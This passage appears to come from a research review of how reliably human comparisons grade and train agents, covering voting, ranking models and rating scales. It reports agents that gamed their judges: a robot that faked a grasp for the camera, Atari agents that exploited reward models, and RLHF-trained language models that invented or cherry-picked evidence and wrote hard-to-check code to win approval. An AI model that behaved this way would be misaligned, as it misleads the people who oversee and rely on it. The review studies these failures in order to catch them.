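In all these experiments, people's comparisons depended partly on the question and what came before it. Researchers disagree about what that implies. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that collecting human feedback is partly survey research. Developers choose the raters, tell them in advance what counts as good, and filter or merge their disagreements. In this view, the wording is part of the measurement, and developers should report and defend it as a survey researcher would.

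Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that sometimes there is no preference to measure. They studied ratings of language models, not gridworld agents. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests were, including pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

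Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who include Booth, also cite the survey view, but their method assumes that people's answers come from a stable reward function. A better interface should change how people use that function to choose, but not the function itself. Their results give this assumption some support. The questions about outcomes and the questions about decisions produced different answers, but each set of answers helped a program learn rewards closer to the true ones when the program assumed the matching model. If the wording had changed what people wanted, the learned rewards would more likely have been worse.

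However, the researchers had taught participants the rewards and removed those who hadn't learned them, so there was a stable standard to recover. The driving study had no points system, so its participants had to weigh speed against safety for themselves, and they may not have decided how to do so before they saw the clips.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by showing people the same pair twice, with either the same question or a different one. If answers change only when the question does, people probably have a stable view and are answering two different questions about it. If answers change just as often when the question stays the same, better wording won't help much. Ghafouri and colleagues propose both kinds of check for language-model ratings. In a gridworld, researchers could also check which answers are correct.

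The question researchers ask should match how they mark the answers. People asked "Which path do you prefer?" decide for themselves whether to judge the outcome, the decisions or the agent. If the correct answer is the policy with the higher average score over 18 boards, researchers should ask which agent would score higher on average over many different boards.

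## Does collecting more judgements correct the errors?

Some answers will be wrong even when researchers ask the right question. Researchers can try to correct these errors by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This works well when people make different mistakes, but it makes a wrong answer more likely when most of them make the same one.

### When a majority beats its members

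Suppose n people answer a question with two options. Each is right with probability q, and one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. For an odd number of people, Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *When the crowd gets it wrong*, give the chance that the majority is right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n,k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k above n/2

With 11 judges, a majority is at least 6, so k, the number of judges who are right, runs from 6 to 11. If each judge is right 65% of the time, independently of the others, the probabilities for those six values of k are 0.183, 0.243, 0.225, 0.140, 0.052 and 0.009. They add up to about 0.85, which is the probability that the majority is right.

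| Judges | Majority right if each is right 65% of the time | Majority right if each is right 42% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 42% |
| 3 | 72% | 38% |
| 11 | 85% | 29% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 5% |

In Solomon and colleagues' study, the same-board group judged harmful updates correctly 42% of the time. If each person had a 42% chance of judging every harmful update correctly, asking more people would make the group's decision worse.

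The table assumes that every judge has the same chance of being right on every pair, which is unlikely. Suppose people are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the pairs, but only 20% of the time on the rest, where the better agent looks worse. Their average is still 65%. A majority of 11 is right about 99% of the time on the first kind of pair and 1% on the second, which gives 74% overall instead of 85%. Adding more judges can't raise the figure above 75%. So a researcher who knows only people's average accuracy can't tell how much a vote will help.

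The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people's mistakes tend to coincide even when they answer in private, because they may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same way of thinking about it. Participants in a gridworld experiment have usually read the same tutorial and then watched the same clip.

Orzechowski and colleagues use a model in which some judges look for themselves and the rest all follow one cue, so those who follow it are all right or all wrong together. If 60% of judges look for themselves and are right 70% of the time, and the other 40% follow a cue that is right half the time, a single judge is right 62% of the time. A majority of five is right about 65% of the time, but a majority of 101 is right only 53% of the time, because when the cue is wrong, only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of a large crowd votes correctly.

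### Voting with a shared bias

A shared tendency to favour one answer has a similar effect. Ana, the imaginary viewer from the discussion of signal detection, was right 72.5% of the time even though she accepted 60% of harmful updates. Suppose many people share Ana's tendencies but their errors are otherwise independent. A majority vote of 11 such people would be right about 74% of the time, but a vote of 101 would be right only 66% of the time, because a majority would accept nearly every harmful update. A very large crowd would accept every update and be right only about the 65% that were improvements, which is worse than Ana alone.

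*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* shows that a different voting threshold can solve this problem. If 11 people like Ana accept an update only when at least nine of them say "improved", they accept 91% of the improvements and 12% of the harmful updates, so they are right 90% of the time. To choose the threshold, a researcher has to know how often people accept each kind of update, which can be measured in a gridworld with agents of known quality. No threshold helps with a harmful update that looks as good to people as an improvement.

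### Behavior that most people misread

*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (Hong, 2026) provides some evidence that people's mistakes cluster on particular items. Hong trained one policy to control many video game characters, each with a written personality. The characters lived on a 6×6 grid and chose actions such as focused work, planning, resting alone or eating quickly. In a pilot study, 30 people read 30 sequences of action labels and chose which of two personality descriptions had produced each one.

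People were right in 612 of 900 answers (68%). On 15 items, at least 80% of people were right. On two items, 70–79% were right, on eight, 40–69%, and on the remaining five, fewer than 40%.

If everyone had a 68% chance of judging each item correctly, a majority of 30 people would be right about 98% of the time, or on about 29 of the 30 items. The actual majority was right on at most 25. Guessing doesn't easily explain the five worst items either, because if everyone had guessed on the 13 hardest items, only one or two would have fallen below 40% correct.

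This pilot tested whether people could recognize a personality, not judge quality. The "correct" description was the one given to the policy, but the character may not have behaved that way. In a separate test with 60 unfamiliar personalities, a computer classifier matched the main version's behavior to the right personality only 17% of the time, compared with 1.7% by chance. On some of the five items, people may have described the behavior more accurately than the answer key. Hong blames the sparse labels, which left out where the characters were and who was nearby. If that is right, a more detailed display would help more than extra readers. Hong kept only the totals for each item, so we can't tell whether a few people did much better than the rest.

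### Giving better judges more weight

A researcher could give more weight to reliable people instead of counting every vote equally. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) estimates reliability from how people's answers vary together, without knowing any correct answers, and gives more weight to people who tend to agree with the others.

The test of weighted voting used groups of 7, 11 and 15 simulated judges, who compared clips of a simulated walking robot, not a gridworld agent. Most of the judges had error rates between 15% and 40%, similar to the 12–37% in an earlier study of people. Weighted votes had lower error rates than simple majorities in about 90% of the groups, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. The advantage was larger when the judges differed more in reliability.

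The method assumes that people make independent errors. If most viewers miss the same fault, a viewer who notices it disagrees with the majority and looks unreliable, because the weights, like kappa, measure agreement rather than accuracy.

Disagreement may also mean that people want different things. In another simulation, 11 judges wanted a robot to run forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. The program could separate the two groups by their weights early in training but not later, because by then the robot had learned to do both and the groups no longer disagreed.

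### Turning comparisons into a ranking

A vote settles one pair of agents. To rank several agents, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, as *RobotArena ∞* (2025) and *RoboArena* (2025) do for robots. Each agent gets a positive score θ, and the model predicts how often people will prefer agent i to agent j:

P(i preferred to j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

A program searches for the scores that make the observed answers most likely. Only the ratios between scores matter, so doubling all of them changes nothing. The formula is the same logistic one as in the preference models above when it is written with the logarithms of the scores. Here, though, each agent has a single score, whichever clip people see.

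In the example below, 30 people compare each pair of three agents.

| | Consistent answers | Circular answers |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 20 to 10 | 20 to 10 |
| B against C | 20 to 10 | 20 to 10 |
| A against C | 24 to 6 | 10 to 20 |
| Fitted scores for A, B and C | 4, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The consistent answers fit the model exactly. A's score is twice B's, so the model predicts that two-thirds of people will prefer A to B. A's score is four times C's, so it predicts that four-fifths, or 24 people out of 30, will prefer A to C. The model could have predicted the result for A and C from the other two pairs, so researchers don't need to test every pair.

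With the circular answers, people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Every agent wins 30 of its 60 comparisons, so all three get the same score and the model predicts an even split for every pair. People had a two-to-one preference in each pair, but someone who saw only the scores would think they couldn't tell the agents apart. If C had beaten A by only 16 to 14, the model would rank A first and C last. It would predict that 59% of people prefer A to C, although fewer than half did.

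Circular answers can arise by chance. If three agents are identical and people compare each pair once, the answers form a circle one time in four. Circles can also arise from a sensible rule, such as preferring the quicker agent unless the other is clearly safer. Suppose A is quick and risky, C is slow and safe, and B is in between. People choose A over B and B over C for speed, but they choose C over A because that difference in safety is large enough to notice. Policy quality is a single number, so the correct ranking can't be circular. With enough answers, a persistent circle therefore shows that people are misjudging at least one pair, although they can also misjudge pairs without producing a circle.

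Collecting more judgements can make a researcher more certain of a wrong ranking without correcting it. If 80% of people who watch layout 1 of the first lava grid prefer the shortcut policy, which is worse on average, the shortcut's score will be four times the detour's. The logarithm of that ratio is 1.39, and its standard error falls from 0.25 after 100 independent answers to 0.025 after 10,000.

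The scores also depend on how researchers treat ties and tasks. *RobotArena ∞* leaves ties out. If 90 out of 100 people see no difference between two agents, eight prefer A and two prefer B, A's score is still four times B's, the same as if 80 had preferred A and 20 had preferred B. Leaving out ties doesn't change the order of the agents, but it makes the gap between them look much too large. *RoboArena* points out that the standard model assumes identical conditions for every comparison, although a specialist robot may win on some tasks and lose overall. In a gridworld, an agent could rise in the ranking because more of its comparisons took place on layouts that suit it.

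Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, show that a complete ranking can change as more judgements are collected. The standard Bradley-Terry model, fitted to people's preferences from *RoboArena*, ranked seven robot policies differently after 2,450 trials than after 5,106. AnyRank, a method that limits the chance of any ranking error to 10%, could not separate the best five policies even with the larger dataset, but it ranked all five above the other two.

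With four of the policies, the standard Bradley-Terry model also reversed the order of two that AnyRank could separate using all the available data. Badithela and colleagues call this an error. However, AnyRank compared the robots' scores for progress on each task, while the Bradley-Terry model used people's preferences, so the conflict may partly reflect what people value.

### Rating one clip at a time

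Pairwise comparison can't reveal that both agents are bad. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate single clips instead. Each of the 20 participants worked with one of three simulated robots, and none of the tasks was a gridworld. Participants spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between pairs, in random order. The clips were one or two seconds long.

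In a study by White and colleagues, people gave about 14.0 ratings a minute but 8.7 pairwise choices. Because each choice covers two clips, they judged more clips a minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating. Most found rating less demanding. On the two tasks with a known reward, robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on choices, or better. The study measured how well the trained robots performed, not how many individual answers were correct, so it doesn't show that people rate more accurately than they compare.

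They also tested scales with two to eight levels. Three to seven levels worked better than two or eight, but one member of the research team gave all the ratings, with three runs per scale. A coarse scale can't separate clips within the same level. If half the clips are rated good and half bad, about half of all pairs will tie. More pairs tie as an agent improves and most of its clips are rated good. People may also become stricter or more tired during a session.

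*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found a similar problem when language models judged descriptions of a simulated spacecraft trying to land, which was not a gridworld task. The models were more accurate when comparing descriptions than when scoring them from 0 to 10. The stronger of the two models gave 1,005 of 2,046 descriptions a score of 0 or 9, so it tied half of the pairs it should have separated. Even when comparing, both models agreed with the true reward only 62–66% of the time if one spacecraft came to rest and the other ran out of time.

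Averaging many ratings, like combining many votes, reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n ratings is σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], where σ² is the variance of one rating. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging 11 raters reduces the variance less than averaging four independent ones would, and even an unlimited number would only match five. *Making better decisions in groups* shows the same leveling off in a simulation.

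### Comparing groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets people compare whole groups of clips. The program arranges similar clips in a circular chart. People choose two groups from the chart and say which is better. The program then turns the answer into as many pairwise preferences as there are clips in the larger group, so preferring a group of eight clips to a group of five produces eight preferences.

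They first tested the method with simulated judges on six tasks, including one gridworld. Agents trained on pairwise choices scored 762 in the gridworld, and those trained on group comparisons scored 770. This is no real difference, because there were only five runs of each and their scores varied by much more than eight points. The method's average advantage of 69% over all six tasks came mostly from the harder robot tasks. The simulated judges also used the true scores to choose informative groups, which real people can't do.

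Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning then taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop, spending 21 minutes on each method. Group comparison produced 86.7% more preferences than pairwise choices, with an error rate of 10.8% compared with 12.8%. Robots trained with group comparison scored 1,043 on average, compared with 648 for pairwise choices, but Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim statistical significance because so few people took part. Participants found group comparison more useful but harder to use.

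One wrong answer about two groups can produce several wrong preferences, so the extra preferences are not all separate judgments. When the simulated judges could provide only a fixed number of preferences, group comparisons chosen by the program did worse than pairwise choices. Group comparisons chosen by the judges did better than pairwise choices, though not significantly (p = 0.078). The advantage of group comparisons seems to come from getting more preferences per answer and choosing informative clips, not from judging individual clips better.

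### More episodes, more layouts or more judges?

A researcher has 11 of the flawless viewers from the earlier example and can show each of them one episode of policy A, which succeeds on 95% of layouts, and one of policy B, which succeeds on 80%.

| What the 11 viewers do | Majority picks A |
|---|---|
| All watch the same two episodes | 57.5% |
| Each watches a different pair of episodes | 70% |
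| Each watches a different pair, and those who see no difference abstain | 86% |

In the first row, the extra viewers add nothing, because nobody misreads the clips and everyone has the same evidence. In the last row, the group does as well as one viewer who has watched 11 episodes of each policy. Letting people abstain matters because most of the votes would otherwise be guesses.

Real viewers also make mistakes of their own, so researchers need to balance several sources of error. Suppose people estimate how many points better one agent is than another. The researcher uses L layouts, E episodes on each layout and J different judges for each episode. The average squared error is:

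σ²(layout)/L + σ²(episode)/(L × E) + σ²(judge)/(L × E × J) + b²

The first three terms come from differences between layouts, luck within a layout, and individual slips. For illustration, the example below assumes standard deviations of 4, 2 and 6 points for these three sources, respectively. The last term, b, is an error that everyone shares, such as misunderstanding the scoring. Each plan below uses 120 judgments. Typical error is the square root of the formula.

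| Layouts | Episodes on each | Judges of each episode | Typical error, no shared error | Typical error, shared error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 30 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 120 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 3.1 |

If new layouts take no extra effort to make, the researcher should use a new one for every judgement. This averages out individual slips just as well as having many people watch the same clip, and it also reduces the error from an unusual layout. Repeating episodes on one layout helps only if the environment or the policy is random, because otherwise every repeat is identical. The formula assumes that slips are independent, so it is safer to ask many people for a few judgements each than a few people for many.

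No plan in the table can bring the typical error below 3 points when everyone shares an error of that size. Better teaching or a clearer display might, but the researcher first has to discover the problem. With 600 judgments to spend on two new agents, a reasonable plan might be:

- 100 judgments of agents whose quality is already known, 20 for each of five kinds of fault. This is enough to reveal a fault that 80% of people misread, but not one that 55% misread.
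- 100 judgments of repeated clips, with five people watching each of 20 clips, to measure how much people disagree about the same evidence.
- 400 judgments of the new agents, each on a different layout.

Researchers comparing many agents can save effort by concentrating on the close pairs. Badithela and colleagues did this and needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than with other rigorous methods. With human judges, however, a pair that nearly everyone gets wrong looks easy, so the program would soon stop collecting judgements on it. Researchers should therefore collect the judgements of known agents first. If these reveal a fault that most people misread, the researchers can change the tutorial or the clips before collecting the other 500 judgements.

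## What happens when human comparisons are used to train or grade agents in richer tasks?

When people grade an existing agent, their mistakes affect its grade but not its behavior. If developers instead train an agent on people's comparisons, training searches for behavior that people rate highly, including bad behavior that they misjudge. A mistake that hardly matters in grading can therefore determine what the agent learns.

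Suppose 1% of possible policies are bad but look better to people than any good policy, and people judge the rest correctly. People will grade a randomly chosen policy correctly 99% of the time. But a developer who tries many policies and keeps the one people like best will end up with a bad policy whenever the search includes at least one of the misleading ones.

| Policies tried | Chance of keeping a bad policy that looks good |
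|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

The danger is smaller if good policies look just as good as the misleading ones. If 10 policies in 100 are good and one only looks good, a developer who picks at random from the top-rated policies gets the misleading one 1 time in 11. If one policy in 1,000 is good and ten only look good, the developer gets a misleading one 10 times in 11. Training on human judgment is riskiest when doing a task is much harder than appearing to do it. Training algorithms improve a policy gradually instead of drawing policies at random, but they too will presumably find the easier behavior first.

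### A robot that seemed to grasp an object

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on human comparisons in Atari games and simulated robot tasks, not gridworlds. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts, and the program records clips of one to two seconds.
2. A person says which of two clips is better.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices. It assumes that people choose by partial return.
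4. The agent trains to maximize the reward that this model predicts, which produces new behavior to compare.

The researchers hid the true rewards from the agents but used them to grade the results. In most of the eight robot tasks, contractors made the comparisons after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Robots trained on 700 human comparisons usually did only slightly worse than robots trained on 700 comparisons computed from the true reward.

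Agents sometimes learned more from people's comparisons than from the true reward. In the driving game Enduro, the agent earns points for passing other cars, which rarely happens by chance. People preferred clips in which the agent made any progress towards passing a car, so the agent trained on their comparisons learned more than one trained on the score with the same algorithm.

In other tasks, people's judgments taught the agent the wrong behavior. OpenAI's 2017 announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

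Asking more people would not have helped, because everyone saw the same misleading picture. A gridworld shown from above has no hidden depth, so this exact mistake can't happen there. But people who see only a short clip or a few layouts can still miss what the agent does next or how it behaves in other layouts.

### Human errors and exploited rewards in Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the method to nine games and looked more closely at what went wrong. Their agents started by imitating an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most experiments, a computer made these comparisons using the game score, but in others, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning made them.

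Human answers worked better than computed ones only in the game Beamrider. The two worked about equally well in most games, but human answers were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues found two kinds of error.

People mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the researchers added random errors to the computed answers at rates in this range, the errors did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are rare in that game, so few comparisons are informative and each mistake probably matters more.

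People also had consistent preferences that differed from the score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes did better by letting the ball go past and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. People may sincerely have preferred a character that stays alive, but that preference did not produce an agent that played well.

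Both teams' reward models are based on the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. If a model would otherwise predict a choice with probability P, it predicts 0.9P + 0.05 instead. This limits the influence of occasional mistakes, but not of preferences that people express repeatedly.

An agent can exploit a reward model even when the answers used to train the model contain no errors. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. These models had apparently been trained on error-free, computed answers. They failed because they predicted reward poorly for behavior that was not in their training data.

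Continued feedback prevented this problem, because judges marked the new behavior as bad as soon as it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they stopped the feedback. But this remedy only works if the judge recognizes the bad behavior. Someone who thinks the robot hand is grasping the object will keep rewarding that behavior, however many new clips they see.

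### Language models that become more convincing

Researchers have since looked for the same problem in language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks and tested whether people could tell when the models were wrong. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers checked the answers against a key and the programs with hidden tests.

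The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each and could consult the story. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run them. None knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers trained one version of the reading model on general preferences between chatbot replies and another on judgments of answers to this kind of question.

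| Task | Rise in outputs people accepted | People's error rate | Wrong outputs people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people accepted more of their outputs. The last column uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. The reading models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried.

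Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues had trained the models. The software cut the stories to roughly a tenth of their average length, so about 87% of the training questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the story at all. Because neither model could learn which answers were right, the main thing left to learn was what made an answer sound right.

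Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the predicted reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues replied that training software often cuts long texts and that real judges don't have time to check long articles either.

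The critique does not overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training, but it greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training causes this, at least for the reading task. The programming result is less affected. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They also accept the general risk, and say it has already occurred in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

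### Can a gridworld reveal these problems?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argue that some human problems may appear only in realistic tasks, such as discussions of questions that involve people's values. They note that much safety research uses video games, robotics or gridworlds because current AI can handle them. They propose experiments in which people play the part of the AI, so that researchers can study human judgment in harder tasks before AI can do them.

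One richer task is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. One debater might recommend a vacation in Bali, the other might object that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and the first might reply that an express service takes only two weeks. A good judge could reach a better answer this way than alone, but a biased judge might pick whichever debater appeals to the bias. Gridworld clips contain no arguments, so people's judgments of them can't show how people respond to arguments.

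Irving and Askell give four reasons why people's answers may be wrong, and gridworlds can test some of them. People may be unable to work out the answer, as many participants were when they had to calculate the best possible final score on the delivery map. They may be biased, for example by assuming that updates help. They may lack knowledge, although a tutorial can supply most of what a gridworld requires. The right answer may also depend on a community's customs, which a gridworld experiment leaves out by giving everyone the same scoring rule.

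The robot hand and the Pong agent show that simple tasks can reveal some problems with human feedback. A problem that appears in a gridworld, where the rules are short and the whole board is visible, will probably also appear in tasks that are harder to follow. But people who judge gridworld agents well may still do badly when an agent can write a persuasive argument, or when checking its work takes hours.

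Gridworlds have the advantage that researchers can calculate the right answer. Knox and colleagues needed the true rewards on the delivery map to discover that one preference model had produced a nearly optimal policy and the other a very bad one. Some realistic tasks also have known answers. Three to five readers with no time limit had settled the correct answers for the stories that Wen and colleagues used. Such tasks avoid part of the trade-off between realism and checkable answers, but each answer takes more work to establish than in a gridworld.

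### Minecraft tasks without a score

In the BASALT competition, agents play Minecraft, a video game about exploring and building. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published people's judgments of these agents in *BEDD*. The four tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house that matches the village's style. None has a reward function, because no simple rule describes a good photograph or a matching house.

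The dataset contains 3,049 pairwise comparisons by 65 people, who spent an average of more than five minutes on each. They compared 17 players, including two human experts and an agent that acted at random. For each pair, they said which player did better overall, explained why, and answered more specific questions. The researchers turned the answers into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system that also estimates how uncertain each score is.

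| Player | Normalized score |
|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the best competition entry | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, the second-best entry | 0.13 |
| Agent trained only to imitate people | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.35 |

As expected, the experts came first by a wide margin and the random agent did badly. This basic check shows only that people notice very large differences. For GoUp and UniTeam, the dataset has no standard other than the human answers, so it can't show whether people ranked them correctly. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each pair of players would have only five or six on each task.

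Answers to the specific questions are more informative than the overall ranking. GoUp made waterfalls almost as reliably as the experts, but chose worse locations and took worse photographs. On the cave task, it searched sensible areas but often failed to find a cave. A gridworld score could similarly fail to distinguish an agent that explores badly from one that doesn't recognize the goal.

Milani and colleagues suggest simple ways to monitor progress, such as counting presses of movement keys or the mouse clicks that place blocks. An agent that never places a block has not built a house. But they warn against training agents on these counts, since an agent could easily raise them without doing the task.

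The benchmark includes a fifth task, obtaining a diamond shovel, which has a reward function. If people compared agents on this task, researchers could check the comparisons against the reward, then look for the same kinds of mistakes in the four tasks that have no reward function.

### Robot movements that people could not tell apart

In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to judge how human a simulated robot hand looked as it opened doors, hammered nails, moved balls and turned a pen between its fingers. The researchers' method, HiMAQ, makes an agent build its movements from short sequences learned from human demonstrations. They combined it with three standard learning algorithms, RLPD, IQL and SAC.

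In one test, people saw a clip of an agent beside a clip of a person controlling the same simulated hand, and chose which showed the person. If they could not tell the difference, they would choose the agent half the time. In another test, they chose the more human-like of two clips.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Mistaken for the human | Chosen as more human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPD alone | 68% | 25% | Not tested |
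| HiMAQ with RLPD | 61% | 43% | 54% |
| HiMAQ with IQL | 68% | 38% | 51% |
| HiMAQ with SAC | 32% | 34% | 52% |

An agent can look human without doing the task well. The SAC version of HiMAQ completed less than half as many tasks as the IQL version, but people found the two about equally human-like. The choice of clips may have hidden the SAC version's failures. For each agent and task, the researchers ranked 25 recordings by success and human-likeness, and people saw clips only from the top five. A viewer who judged skill from these clips would probably overrate an agent that usually fails.

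People found the pen task hardest to judge. Viewers mistook the best agents for the human nearly half the time, and Luqman and colleagues conclude that the agents' movements were nearly indistinguishable from a person's. But their measurements give some reason to doubt this, because HiMAQ with RLPD was less human-like on the pen task than on the door or hammer tasks by all four measures of similarity to human movement. These scores may not be fully comparable between tasks, but viewers may have been unable to see the differences in such small finger movements.

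The study is also too small to tell us much about one agent on one task. With 22 people judging 24 pairs each, an even split would give about 53 judgments per agent, or 13 per agent on each task. The standard error would be about 7 percentage points for an agent's overall result and 14 points for its result on a single task. Luqman and colleagues did no significance tests and say a larger study would strengthen the findings.

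### Which studies could check people's answers?

| Study | Independent measure | Where the human answer was the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | True rewards and game scores | New behaviors with no reward function, such as a robot's backflip |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Game scores | Nowhere |
| Wen and colleagues | Answer keys and program tests | Nowhere |
| Milani and colleagues | None for overall quality | All four tasks |
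| Luqman and colleagues | Which clip was human, task success and similarity to human movement | Which of two agents looked more human |

When human approval rises during training, a researcher needs an independent measure, such as a game score, to tell whether the agent is improving or just getting better at looking good. Such measures don't always capture what people want. For example, a game score that ignores deaths is a poor guide for someone who wants the character to survive.

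Researchers could study this in gridworlds by training an agent on real people's comparisons, saving ten versions along the way and calculating each one's policy quality. New participants would then compare each version with the original agent. If they increasingly preferred the later versions while policy quality fell, training would be exploiting their mistakes.

The researchers could run the experiment twice, once showing the whole board and once hiding some cells, as the robot's hand hid the object. If quality fell only when cells were hidden, the obvious remedy would be a better display. If it fell in both cases, people would be misjudging behavior they could see. Grading the agents from both runs would take about 5,800 comparisons beyond those used for training. This assumes about 290 answers for each version of an agent, enough to measure approval to within roughly 5 percentage points.
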